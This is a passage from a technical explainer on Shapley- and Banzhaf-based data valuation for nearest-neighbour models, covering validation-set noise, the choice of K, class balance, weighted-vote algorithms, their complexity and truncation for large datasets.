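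For other models, the treatment of small subsets can matter much more. Diehl and Wilson gave every subset below a cut-off size the score of an untrained model, and varied the cut-off from zero to 10% of the dataset. On a credit dataset, the choice of cut-off could change the median training point's payout by about five times the average payout. An analyst may make this choice without noticing. According to Diehl and Wilson, the data valuation package OpenDataVal ignores subsets of fewer than five points by default.

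### The validation set

Because Shapley values are additive, a training point's value is the average of its values for the individual validation points. Moving or relabelling a validation point changes one term in each training point's average, so some dependence on the validation set is unavoidable.

More surprisingly, Shen and colleagues found that random noise in the validation inputs shifts the values in a consistent direction. They used K = 5, the corrected utility and a two-dimensional dataset with two overlapping classes. As the noise increased, the average value fell, the values became less spread out and fewer were positive. The same happened on a real dataset of credit card customers.

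They then separated validation points near the class boundary from the rest, based on how mixed the labels of the five nearest training points were. With a single validation point, noise pushed the values close to zero if the point was near the boundary, but otherwise the values kept their signs and shrank only a little. With two validation points from different classes, the number of training points with positive values fell by about 700 when both points were away from the boundary, and by about 500 and 300 in the other two cases.

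The average falls because of efficiency, which makes it equal to $(v(D) - 1/C)/N$ under the corrected utility. Noise usually moves some validation points into areas where their labels are less common, which lowers $v(D)$. With two classes, the average value halves if the share of correct votes falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

Individual values shrink because Shapley values add across validation points. Suppose two validation points are in the same place but have opposite labels. With two classes, their corrected utilities add up to 1 for every training subset, including the empty one. No training point can change that total, so each training point's values for the two validation points cancel exactly. This cancellation increases as noise mixes the two classes more.

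By the same argument, flipping a validation point's label in a two-class problem reverses the sign of every value in its column. If a random 10% of validation labels are wrong, the values shrink by 20% on average, since 90% of the columns count in the right direction and 10% in the wrong one. The ranking gets noisier but isn't biased. Errors concentrated in one class or one kind of input do more harm, because they lower the values of the training points that would have helped there. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on data values and privacy, says that whoever computes the values has to maintain "a clean, representative validation set".

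Shen and colleagues propose a correction for noisy validation inputs. It rescales the values from boundary and non-boundary points separately so that each group's spread matches its noise-free spread, then adds a constant that restores the original share of positive values. On the synthetic data and six real datasets, the corrected values came close to the clean ones in spread and in the number of positive values. But the correction is largely designed to match these quantities, so the match is weak evidence that it recovers the clean ranking. It also needs summary statistics from the clean validation set. Anyone who has that set can compute the values from it directly, so the correction would mainly help when the set's owner can share only a noisy copy.

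### Checking whether the validation set is large enough

A useful check is to divide the validation set into two random halves, compute the values on each half and compare the rankings. This takes almost no extra computation, because the recursion already produces a separate column for each validation point, and one only has to average the columns within each half. Kendall's rank correlation measures agreement over the whole ranking, but for inspecting the lowest-valued 10% of points, the number of points in the lowest 10% on both halves is more informative. Several random splits give a more reliable answer than one.

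Low agreement means that the ranking depends heavily on which validation points were sampled. This can easily happen. K training points vote on each validation point, so $M$ validation points produce $MK$ votes. Wang and colleagues used validation sets a tenth the size of their training sets. With K = 5, that is one vote for every two training points, so at least half of the training points have no vote in the full classifier. Their values come entirely from smaller subsets of the training data and tend to be close together, which makes their order unstable.

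High agreement between the values computed on two random halves of the validation set doesn't show that the set is representative, because both halves share the same bias. If every validation email comes from one company, both sets of values will be too low for training emails that would help classify email from elsewhere. One can look for this problem by grouping the validation points by source or date and comparing the values from each group.

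### Choosing K

K has surprisingly little effect on which points look mislabelled. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in nine two-class datasets and computed the values for every K from 1 to 15. In a separate test, they added strong noise to the inputs of 10% of the points instead. They measured detection by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad point ranks as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Four of the datasets show the range of results:

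| Dataset | Wrong labels, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 15 | Noisy inputs, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.822 |
| Apsfail | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.763 |
| CPU | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.766 |
| Click | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.553 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.545 |

In the test with wrong labels, results for the best and worst K differed by no more than 0.02 on any of the nine datasets. The choice of K mattered more in the test with noisy inputs, where a large K helped on Apsfail and CPU. In both tests, results varied much more between datasets than between values of K.

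The explicit formula for the original values suggests why. It doesn't contain K for points at rank K or beyond, so changing K from 1 to 15 affects only the values of the 14 training points nearest each validation point. The corrected utility adds a term that depends on K, but this term doesn't affect the ranking when the validation set is balanced.

Changing K has a large effect on the values of the nearest points. With K = 1, the closest point can have a value as high as 1 and the second closest as high as 1/2, while with K = 15 none of the 15 closest can exceed 1/15. A small K therefore concentrates the credit on a few points, and moving the validation point slightly can shift much of that credit to a different training point. This matters more for dividing money than for finding bad labels.

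If the KNN classifier will be used for predictions, the values should be computed with the same K, since they describe that classifier's performance. Accuracy can depend strongly on K. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues reported 77% with K = 1, 73% with K = 2 and 84% with K = 5. If the goal is only to find bad labels, K = 5 is a reasonable default, and the calculation is easy to repeat with another K. Giving nearer neighbours larger votes can reduce the dependence on K, as *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) found for noisy inputs.

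### Measuring distance

The values for unweighted KNN depend on distance only through the ranking of the training points. Squaring every distance therefore has no effect, but rescaling a single input can change the ranking and therefore the values. Suppose each training point is a loan applicant, described by age in years and income in dollars. With straight-line distance, a $1,000 difference in income outweighs any possible difference in age, so the nearest neighbours are the people with the most similar incomes. Dividing each input by its standard deviation gives age and income comparable influence.

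For images and text, researchers usually measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its inputs. Wang and colleagues scaled each embedding to length 1. After that scaling, straight-line distance and the angle between embeddings, two common measures, rank the points in the same order, so both give the same neighbours. The choice of embedding can still change the neighbours, because different networks can place different examples close together.

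### Class balance

In Jia and colleagues' experiment with photos of dogs and fish, the fish had lower values. The training fish were closer to photos of the other class than the training dogs were, and a training photo's influence declines steeply with its distance rank. With 1,800 training points, a fish that is 10th nearest to a test dog can lose almost 0.1 on that photo, while a dog that is 500th nearest to a test fish can lose at most 0.0014. Unequal class sizes can't explain the fish's lower values, since the experiment used 900 training photos and 300 test photos of each class.

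Removing the lowest-valued photos from this dataset would therefore tend to remove more fish than dogs, even if every label were correct. Ranking the photos within each class avoids that imbalance and makes it easier to find a mislabelled dog whose value is low for a dog but ordinary for a fish.

Unequal class sizes can have an even larger effect. Imagine a training set of 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, all correctly labelled, with K = 5. Suppose the classes are so distinct that every validation email is closer to all the training emails of its own class than to any of the other class. The classifier is then perfect, and the recursions give the following values:

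| Utility | Share of spam in the validation set | Value of each legitimate email | Value of each spam email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.00056 | 0.00500 |
| Original | 10% | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Corrected | 50% | 0.00006 | 0.00450 |
| Corrected | 10% | 0.00060 | −0.00042 |

With the original utility, an email's value is its class's share of the validation set divided by the number of training emails in that class. With a balanced validation set, a spam email is worth nine times as much as a legitimate one, because the training set has nine times as many legitimate emails. When the validation set has the same class proportions as the training set, all emails have the same value.

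The last row is more troubling because every spam email has a negative value, although the classifier needs spam examples and all of them are correctly labelled. In subsets of fewer than five emails, every email gets a vote however far away it is, so adding spam lowers the score on the legitimate emails that make up 90% of the validation set. The sign also depends on the score of the empty set. If that score were 0 instead of 1/2, each spam email would have a positive value of about 0.00008.

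An analyst can choose the weight of each class after computing the values. To do this, the analyst averages each training point's values separately over the legitimate and the spam validation emails, then takes a weighted sum of the two averages. Equal weights treat the classes as equally important, and a larger weight on legitimate emails makes sense if blocking one is worse than letting spam through. *CS-Shapley* (2022) changes the utility itself, measuring a training point's contribution by accuracy on its own class and using accuracy on the other classes as a discount.

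Tamine and colleagues offer a way to check how much such weights matter. They plot each training point with its two averages as coordinates. Every choice of weights is then a direction in the plot, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Their robustness score is based on how far the direction must turn, on average, before a given number of pairs of points swap places in the ranking. The score covers every direction, including those with negative weights, which make no sense for class importance. For the email example, it would be simpler to rank the training emails under the smallest and largest plausible weights for spam and see which ones change position.

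## Weighted votes, regression and the Banzhaf value

So far, each of the K nearest neighbours has had one vote. Weighted KNN gives nearer neighbours larger votes. A common choice is $w = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the neighbour's distance from the validation point. Jia and colleagues score such a classifier by the right label's share of the total vote:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_{j \in N_K(S)} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j \in N_K(S)} w_j}$$

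Here $N_K(S)$ is the set of the K nearest points in $S$, or all of $S$ if it has fewer than K, and $c_j$ is again 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one.

The values now depend on the distances themselves as well as their order. Neighbours at distances 1 and 2 get votes of 0.37 and 0.14. If we express the same distances in a unit ten times smaller, as 10 and 20, the nearer neighbour's vote is 22,000 times as large as the other's. The classifier then behaves almost as if K were 1. An analyst therefore has to choose the scale of the distances before computing the values.

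### Why the recursion fails

The recursion works because exchanging two adjacent points changes the utility by the same amount in every subset where the exchange matters. With weighted votes, that amount can depend on the other voters in the subset. Suppose K = 2, point $i$ has the right label, point $i+1$ has a wrong one, and each has a vote of weight 1. If the other voter also has a wrong label, having $i$ instead of $i+1$ raises the right label's share from 0 to 1/2 when that voter's weight is 1, but only to 1/4 when it is 3.

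A recursion no longer works because the utility divides by the total vote, which depends on which points vote. With 1,000 training points and K = 5, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five voters, and each can have a different total. If the denominator were constant, the exchange would always add $w_i c_i - w_{i+1} c_{i+1}$ over that constant, and a recursion would still work.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues evaluated every set of at most K points and counted how many larger subsets have the same voters. This is enough because a subset's utility depends only on its K nearest members. The running time is $O(N^K)$, which is polynomial but too slow to be of much use. Wang, Mittal and Jia, in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, extrapolated from smaller runs that 100 training points with K = 5 would take at least 1,000 hours.

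Jia and colleagues therefore also improved the Monte Carlo method. The program adds points in a random order, keeps a list of the K nearest so far, and rescores the classifier only when a new point enters the list. For a fixed error, the sufficient number of orders no longer grows with $N$, and the total time is $O\!\left(\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log K\log\frac{K}{\delta}\right)$. But most values shrink as the training set grows, so the same error becomes larger relative to them.

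### Regression with equal votes

For KNN regression, Jia and colleagues did find an $O(N \log N)$ algorithm, provided that all votes are equal and the utility divides the sum of the neighbours' target values by K for every subset:

$$v(S) = -\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N_K(S)} y_j - y_{\text{val}}\right)^2$$

Consider again the exchange of adjacent points $i$ and $i+1$, and let $T$ be the sum of the other voters' targets. When the exchange matters, it changes the utility by

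$$\frac{y_{i+1}-y_i}{K}\left[\frac{y_i+y_{i+1}+2T}{K} - 2y_{\text{val}}\right]$$

This amount varies from subset to subset, but only through $T$, and $T$ is not squared. So we need only the average of $T$, which follows from how often each other point votes. The recursion becomes

$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{y_{i+1}-y_i}{K}\left[\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}\left(\frac{y_i+y_{i+1}}{K}-2y_{\text{val}}\right)+\frac{2}{K}\sum_{l\ne i,\,i+1}p_l\,y_l\right]$$

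Here $p_l$ is the share of subsets, under the same weights as in the unweighted proof, in which the exchange matters and point $l$ also votes. If we write $k_n = \min(K,n)$ and $q(n) = k_n(k_n-1)/(2n(n-1))$, then $p_l$ is $q(i)$ for points nearer than $i$ and $q(l-1)$ for points farther than $i+1$. Running totals of the targets give the sum without a new pass for each point. For a training set of at least K points, the calculation starts from

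$$\phi_N = \frac{y_N}{N}\left[2y_{\text{val}} - \frac{y_N + (K-1)\,\bar{y}}{K}\right]$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average target of all the other points.

The fixed divisor causes more problems in regression than in classification. With K = 5, a model trained on a single house worth $300,000 predicts a price of $60,000. Adding a constant to every target, such as when converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, can also change the data values, even though this doesn't change the full model's errors. Dividing by the number of neighbours present would fix both problems, but the denominator would then change with the subset even when all votes have equal weight.

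### Hard labels turn the problem into counting

Wang, Mittal and Jia avoided the denominator by changing the utility. For a hard-label classifier with two classes, they counted votes for the right label as positive and votes for the wrong label as negative. The utility is 1 if the votes add up to zero or more and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the sign of the sum and no division is needed.

They also rounded the votes to $W$ equally spaced levels between 0 and 1, so that many subsets have the same sum. With eight levels and K = 5, the sum can take at most 71 values, however large the training set is.

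A training point's marginal contribution is now 1, 0 or −1, and computing its Shapley value means counting the subsets in which it changes the prediction. Take a point $i$ with the right label. If fewer than K points are present, $i$ joins the voters, and it changes the prediction if the sum was negative but no lower than $-w_i$. If there are already K voters, $i$ replaces the farthest one, point $e$. It then changes the prediction if the sum is negative with $e$ and zero or more with $i$. Collecting both cases gives

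$$\phi_i = \pm\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\frac{G_{i,s}}{\binom{N-1}{s}} + \sum_{e>\max(i,K)}\gamma_e\,R_{i,e}\right], \qquad \gamma_e = \frac{K!\,(e-1-K)!}{e!}$$

with a plus sign for a right label and a minus sign for a wrong one. $G_{i,s}$ is the number of subsets of $s$ points in which adding $i$ changes the prediction. $R_{i,e}$ is the number of sets of K − 1 other voters with which replacing $e$ by $i$ changes it.

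If the $e$ nearest points arrive in random order, the weight $\gamma_e$ is the chance that K particular points come first and $i$ comes next. Points farther away than the $e$-th nearest point do not affect whether $i$ replaces it, so they can be left out of the formula.

Dynamic programming computes the counts by building the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Every set of $s$ voters consists of its farthest member and $s-1$ nearer ones, so a table of how many sets have each size and sum can be filled in one training point at a time, without listing the sets. Wang, Mittal and Jia build such a table for each training point, which takes $O(WK^2N^2)$ time in total.

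That is much faster than $O(N^K)$, but still slow for a large dataset. The open-source Python library shapiq implements the algorithm with eight levels by default. In shapiq's tutorial *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, the weighted method took an average of 2.5 seconds with 200 training points, while the unweighted method took 0.18 seconds with 100,000.

With hard labels, ties matter because papers score them differently. Wang, Mittal and Jia count a tie as correct, while Zhang and colleagues count it as wrong. If K = 2 and the two voters have equal weights but disagree, the same classifier scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Rounding the weights makes ties more common, and an odd K doesn't prevent them in small subsets.

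### A faster approximation

Wang, Mittal and Jia also proposed ignoring every set of voters whose farthest member ranks beyond a limit $M^*$. This reduces the running time to $O(WK^2NM^*)$, or $O(WK^2N^{1.5})$ with their usual choice of $M^* = \sqrt{N}$. The error in each value is at most of order $K/M^*$. This bound always holds, unlike a Monte Carlo bound, and the method is deterministic. The method also preserves symmetry and the null player property, but not efficiency, because leaving out subsets can only move a value towards zero.

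The guarantee is useful for large values but nearly useless for small ones. With 100,000 training points, K = 5 and $M^* = 316$, the error bound is about 0.016. The nearest neighbours can have values well above that, but the average value is at most 0.00001.

For a single validation point, the approximate value also has the same sign as the exact one. This is a weak guarantee, because the sign depends only on whether the training point's label matches the validation point's. Adding a point with a matching label can't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, as long as nearer points have votes at least as large as farther ones. The average over validation points can still have the wrong sign, because the approximation shrinks some terms more than others.

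Wang, Mittal and Jia report that the approximation was almost a million times faster than Monte Carlo sampling for 100,000 points. But they used a worst-case bound to set the number of sampled orders, so the speedup in practice is probably smaller. A better argument for the approximation is that it found bad labels about as well as the exact weighted values on most of their datasets.

### Duplicating points changes the game

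Zhang, Liu and Gionis (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for Weighted k-Nearest Neighbors*, used the fast unweighted method instead. The simplest version of their idea replaces a point that has a vote of 2 with two identical points that have one vote each, computes ordinary KNN-Shapley values, and adds up the values of the copies. Their algorithm gets this result without storing the copies, in time close to linear in the size of the original dataset.

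For example, suppose a point with the right label has a vote of 2, a point with the wrong label has a vote of 1, and K is large enough for every point to vote. The utility is the right label's share of the vote, or 1/2 for the empty set.

| | Right-labelled point | Wrong-labelled point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted classifier | 7/12 | −5/12 | 1/6 |
| After duplication | 11/18 | −4/9 | 1/6 |

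The totals agree because the full classifier makes the same prediction either way. The split differs because the two copies can arrive separately. In a third of the orders, the wrong-labelled point arrives between them, when the right-labelled point has only half its vote. This cannot happen in the original game, where a training point is either present or absent.

Zhang, Liu and Gionis call their values a natural variant of weighted KNN-Shapley and give a set of axioms that characterises them. The variant may work just as well for ranking training points, but it gives the wrong amounts under a contract that promises contributors the Shapley value of a weighted classifier. The duplication method also left regression unsolved.

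### Grouping subsets by total weight

Lyu and Peng found a way to keep the denominator. They also round the votes, so that many sets of voters have the same total vote. Sets with the same total have the same denominator, so one can add up their numerators and then divide.

The main case is weighted regression, where the prediction is a weighted average of the targets and the utility is minus the squared error. For each training point, let $r_j = w_j(y_j - y_{\text{val}})$. If the votes $w_j$ of a set of voters sum to $A$ and their $r_j$ sum to $R$, the prediction error is $R/A$ and the utility is $-R^2/A^2$.

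Lyu and Peng illustrate the grouping with four points, K = 2 and a validation target of 5:

| Point | Vote | Target | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Of the six pairs, four have a total vote of 3: points 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. Their values of $R$ are 0, 5, −4 and 1. The squares add up to 42, so the four utilities add up to −42/9.

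Four pairs are easy to list. For larger training sets, the algorithm stores three numbers for each group of sets: the number of sets, the sum of their $R$, and the sum of their $R^2$. When a point with value $r$ joins every set in a group, each $R^2$ becomes $R^2 + 2rR + r^2$, so the algorithm can compute the new sum from the three stored numbers.

For instance, points 2 and 3 are the two single-point sets with a total vote of 1. Their three numbers are 2, −2 + 3 = 1 and 4 + 9 = 13. When point 4 joins both, the sum of squares becomes 13 + 2 × (−2) × 1 + 4 × 2 = 17, and the total vote of each set becomes 3, so the two utilities add up to −17/9. When point 1 joins instead, the sum of squares is 13 + 4 + 8 = 25, and the utilities add up to −25/9. These two totals sum to the −42/9 above.

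To turn such sums into Shapley values, we need to know the order of the points by distance. Suppose they are numbered from nearest to farthest, and score the empty set as 0 for simplicity. Point 1 then gets credit in four ways:

- If it arrives first, the utility changes from 0 to −1. This has a weight of 1/4 and contributes −1/4.
- If it joins one other point, the changes for the three possible partners add up to 101/9. Each has a weight of 1/12, so they contribute 101/108.
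- If it replaces point 3 as a voter, the remaining voter is point 2, and the utility rises by 1/4. The weight $\gamma_3$ is 1/3, which gives 1/12.
- If it replaces point 4, the remaining voter is point 2 or point 3. The changes add up to −25/9 + 17/9 = −8/9, and with $\gamma_4$ = 1/12 they contribute −2/27.

The total is 25/36, or 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.66 for point 2, −2.12 for point 3 and 0.76 for point 4. The four values add up to zero, because points 1 and 2 together predict exactly 5 and the full set has no error. Point 4 has the highest value although it doesn't vote in the full model. Most of its value comes from correcting point 3's poor prediction when those are the only two points in the set.

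As in classification, the signs of the values depend on how we score the empty set. If we instead treat it as predicting 0, its squared error is 25 and every value rises by 6.25, so even point 3 looks helpful.

A direct version of this method builds separate tables for each training point and takes $O(WK^2N^2)$ time. Lyu and Peng reduced this to $O(WK^2N)$ after sorting by building tables that all the training points share. The algorithm gets the sums for subsets without point $i$ by running the update rule backwards and subtracting the sets that contain $i$. The subtraction loses numerical accuracy as $K$ grows, so their program handles the $2K$ nearest points by the direct method.

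With K = 5 and eight levels, the new algorithm computes the values for one validation point in 0.87 seconds with 10,000 training points and 8.5 seconds with 100,000. The direct algorithm takes 71.5 seconds with 10,000 points.

Classification requires storing even fewer numbers. The soft-label utility is $R/A$, with $r_j$ equal to $w_j$ for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the algorithm doesn't need the sum of $R^2$. For hard labels with two classes, it needs only the number of sets in each group. Both cases take $O(WK^2N)$ time, so speed is no longer a reason to prefer hard labels. When all votes are equal, the algorithm also gives exact values for ordinary regression if the prediction divides by the number of neighbours present.

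### What rounding and sampling do to the ranking

These values are exact for a classifier or regressor with rounded votes. Wang, Mittal and Jia proved that, for their hard-label utility, rounding can create ties between values but never reverses their order. This holds for each validation point separately, but the order can still change when values are averaged over validation points, because rounding changes some values more than others. For regression with eight levels and 30 validation points, Lyu and Peng found an average rank correlation of 0.962 between the values with and without rounding. The lowest correlation was 0.890.

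They also give an algorithm that needs no rounding. It uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{A^2} = \int_0^\infty t\,e^{-tA}\,dt$$

For a fixed $t$, $e^{-tA}$ is a product with one factor for each voter, so the algorithm can add a point to many sets at once even if their total votes all differ. It repeats this for a limited number of values of $t$ and combines the results to estimate the integral. The user chooses the permitted error in advance, and the running time is still linear in $N$ after sorting. Lyu and Peng proved the error bound for exact arithmetic. They also tested the program with ordinary computer arithmetic against full enumeration 72,000 times on small datasets, and it always stayed within the permitted error.

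Monte Carlo estimates can be much farther off. Given the same computing time as the exact method, their rank correlation with the exact values was as low as 0.34 for 100,000 training points. Much of the exact method's advantage comes from its speed. When Lyu and Peng gave Monte Carlo as much time as the slower direct algorithm needs, the correlation was 0.94 for 1,000 points and 0.95 for 3,000. But the size of the training set matters even without a time limit. With 3,000 orders, the correlation was only 0.45 for 100,000 points.

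Owen sampling, which draws random subsets and varies the chance of including each point from 0 to 1, narrows the gap. Given the same running time as the exact algorithm, it reached a median correlation of 0.973 for 150 points but stayed below 0.95 for 1,000 or more. For small training sets, a good sampler without rounding can be about as faithful to the original weighted model as an exact calculation with eight levels.

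### Limits on exact calculation

The running time of $O(WK^2N)$ grows with the number of levels, and that number doubles with every extra bit of precision in the votes. Lyu and Peng proved that no exact algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because the answer can be too long to write down. In their construction, $n+1$ training points have whole-number votes of at most $n$ bits, and one point's Shapley value is a fraction whose denominator has at least $2^{n-1}$ bits. For 41 points, the denominator would fill about 69 gigabytes. Approximate values don't have this problem, and a few correct digits are enough in practice.

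Computing the Shapley value also becomes harder when the loss is the absolute error instead of the squared error. Lyu and Peng proved that the problem is then #P-hard, even when all votes are equal. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many selections from a list of numbers add up to a given total. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem.

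The difficulty comes from the kink in the absolute error at zero. Comparing Shapley values for slightly different targets gives the number of subsets whose average is exactly at the kink, which amounts to solving a counting problem of this kind. If the targets are also rounded to a grid, an exact algorithm is practical again, but its running time grows as the grid gets finer.

Both proofs use examples in which every training point votes, so K equals $N$. Lyu and Peng extend the second proof to cases where K grows as a power of $N$. With K fixed at 5, even the 2019 enumeration takes polynomial time. The results therefore rule out a fast exact method that works for every K and every precision, but they don't rule one out for a typical nearest-neighbour model.

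### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. John Banzhaf's 1965 measure of voting power gives equal weight to every subset:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\left[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\right]$$

This is the average marginal contribution of $i$ when a coin toss decides whether each other point is present. Like leave-one-out, it lacks only efficiency among the four Shapley properties. In the earlier example with K = 2 and the labels right, wrong, right and wrong, the original utility gives:

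| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/8 | −1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 5/8 |

The Banzhaf values add up to more than 1/2, the utility of the full set. Multiplying each value by 0.8 corrects the total. This kind of rescaling is common, but it fails when the values add up to zero, and it reverses the sign of every value when their total and the utility have opposite signs.

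For KNN, a more important difference is how quickly influence fades with distance. A random subset chosen by coin tosses usually contains about half of the training set, and so about half of the points nearer than $i$. If $i$ has a high rank, it almost never gets a vote. With K = 5, the chance that a new point gets a vote is:

| Distance rank | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
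| 20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.0000000004 |

This is why the original points in Zhang and colleagues' small dataset kept the same Banzhaf values when a distant cluster of randomly labelled points was added, even though their Shapley values fell. The added points had Banzhaf values of zero. When money is at stake, using the Banzhaf value makes it much harder to dilute other people's shares with junk data.

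Ignoring distant points makes it hard to rank most of a large training set using a small validation set. With K = 5, each validation point gives a noticeable Banzhaf value to only about 20 training points, so 100 validation points can distinguish at most about 2,000 training points from the rest. If the training set has 100,000 points, the order of the others depends on differences too small to mean much.

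### Computing Banzhaf values for KNN

Zhang and colleagues proved that computing the Banzhaf value of a training point in a hard-label KNN classifier is #P-hard. They related the problem to weighted majority games, in which members with different numbers of votes decide by majority. When K is as large as the training set, every point votes, so a weighted KNN classifier is such a game. The point's Banzhaf value is then its voting power, which earlier work had shown to be #P-hard to compute.

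As with the Shapley value, small K and rounded votes make exact calculation practical. For weighted KNN, Zhang and colleagues count sets of voters by size, sum and farthest member, much as Wang, Mittal and Jia do. They give the running time as $O(WKN^2)$, where $W$ is the largest possible sum of K votes. Wang, Mittal and Jia use $W$ for the number of levels a single vote can take. With the same definition, the two running times grow at the same rate, although Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as faster by a factor of K.

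Their algorithm for unweighted KNN is a clearer advance and runs in $O(NK^2)$ time after sorting. For each training point $i$, it splits every subset into the points nearer than $i$ and those farther away. One table counts the possible sets of nearer points by their size and the balance of their votes, and other tables do the same for farther points. Because all votes have equal weight, the only thing that matters about the voter that $i$ replaces is whether its label is right, so all training points can use the same tables.

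Zhang and colleagues timed the algorithms on synthetic data with one validation point and a limit of ten hours. Direct enumeration didn't finish for 30 training points. The weighted algorithm finished for 10,000 points and the unweighted one for a million. The exact hard-label Shapley algorithms of Wang, Mittal and Jia didn't finish for 10,000. The original recursion for soft-label Shapley values was faster than any of these. The Banzhaf counts can be as large as $2^{N-1}$, and arithmetic on such large numbers slows the calculation.

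Sampling is also easier for the Banzhaf value. One random subset, chosen by coin tosses, can give a marginal contribution for every training point at once. For 10,000 points, this method was about 25 times faster than the exact weighted algorithm, and its largest error was about 2% of the highest value. It was no faster than the exact unweighted algorithm. Sampling by random orders worked less well, because the Banzhaf value gives much weight only to subsets near the middle of each order.

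Lyu and Peng's shared tables also work for the Banzhaf value if the Shapley weights for small subsets are replaced with $1/2^{N-1}$ and $\gamma_e$ with $1/2^{e-1}$. This removes a factor of $N$ from the time for weighted classifiers and also covers regression, which Zhang and colleagues had left as an open problem two months earlier.

The choice between soft and hard labels matters at least as much as the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf. Under a hard-label utility, a mislabelled point surrounded by correctly labelled ones may never change a prediction, so its value is close to zero. A soft-label utility still counts its wrong vote. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, soft-label Shapley values identified more of the flipped labels, but correcting the points with the lowest hard-label values improved accuracy more.

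## Valuing very large training sets

For inputs of $d$ numbers, the exact algorithm needs on the order of $Nd + N\log N$ operations per validation point to measure and sort the distances. In 2019, this took more than three minutes per validation point for 10 million Flickr photos. Jia and colleagues also considered uses such as document retrieval, where new queries keep arriving and the values need updating after each one.

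### Keeping only the nearest points

A training point at rank $i$ has a value of at most $1/i$ in size, so a calculation can ignore the distant points and still limit its error. Jia and colleagues choose a permitted error $\varepsilon$, set $K^* = \max(K, \lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil)$, and compute

$$\hat\phi_i = 0 \;\text{ for } i \ge K^*, \qquad \hat\phi_i = \hat\phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i} \;\text{ for } i < K^*$$

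Every value is then within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one. The true values from rank $K^*$ outwards are at most $1/K^*$ in size, so replacing them with zero introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The nearer points follow the same recursion, so they are all off by the same amount, $\phi_{K^*}$, which is also at most $\varepsilon$. The calculation needs only the labels of the $K^*$ nearest points, in order.

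In the earlier example with K = 2 and the labels right, wrong, right and wrong, the exact values are 1/3, −1/6, 1/3 and 0. With $K^* = 3$, the truncated values are 0, −1/2, 0 and 0. The harmful point still has the lowest value, but the helpful points now have a value of zero. These truncated values equal the leave-one-out values. This happens whenever $K^* = K+1$, because the truncated recursion then gives $(c_i - c_{K+1})/K$ to each of the K nearest points and zero to the rest, which is the leave-one-out formula. Raising $K^*$ further moves the values gradually from leave-one-out to Shapley.

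Truncation also breaks efficiency. The truncated values add up to $v(D) - c_{K^*}$, so if every label is right, they are all zero although the classifier is perfect. Starting from $c_{K^*}/K^*$ instead of zero fixes this and gives the exact Shapley values for a training set containing only the $K^*$ nearest points. The error is still at most $\varepsilon$.

Wang and Jia extend the theorem to the corrected utility. They give each distant point a value of $\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac12 - \frac1C\right)$, the midpoint of the range in which its true value can lie. They use the corrected recursion for the nearer points. The error bound grows only by a term of order $(\log K)/N$.

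### What an error of 0.1 means

The average value is at most $1/N$, which is 0.00002 for CIFAR-10's standard training set of 50,000 photos. A permitted error of 0.1 is 5,000 times this maximum. Reducing the error to $1/N$ would require $K^* = N$, so the full sort would be needed again.

The theorem also guarantees little about the ranking. For a single validation point, truncation keeps the order of the $K^*$ nearest points and ties all the others at zero. Averaging over validation points can reverse the order of two training points. Suppose $K^*= 10$ and there are 100 validation points. Training point A is 9th nearest to one of them and far from the rest, while training point B is 12th nearest to all 100. B's exact value can be as high as 1/12, or 0.083, and A's is about 0.001 at most. Truncation gives B a value of zero but can still give A about 0.001, which would rank A above B.

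Coverage, the share of training points that get a non-zero value, is a more practical guide than $\varepsilon$. With $M$ validation points, at most $M(K^*-1)$ training points can get a non-zero value. For 100 validation points and $K^* = 10$, that is 900 points, so at least 98% of the CIFAR-10 training set ties at zero. With 10,000 validation points and $K^* = 100$, the average training point appears in about 20 of the lists of nearest neighbours, so many more points can be ranked.

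The ignored values can be large in total. Suppose K = 5, there are 50,000 training points, and half of the labels match the validation point's label at every distance. The absolute values of the nine nearest points then add up to about 0.8, and those of all the others to about 4.3. Much of this would cancel when averaged over the validation points, because a distant photo labelled "dog" has a small positive value for each validation photo of a dog and a small negative value for each photo of something else. Ignoring values is more serious for a training point that ranks around 50th for many similar validation points, since its values mostly have the same sign.

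### Finding the neighbours by hashing

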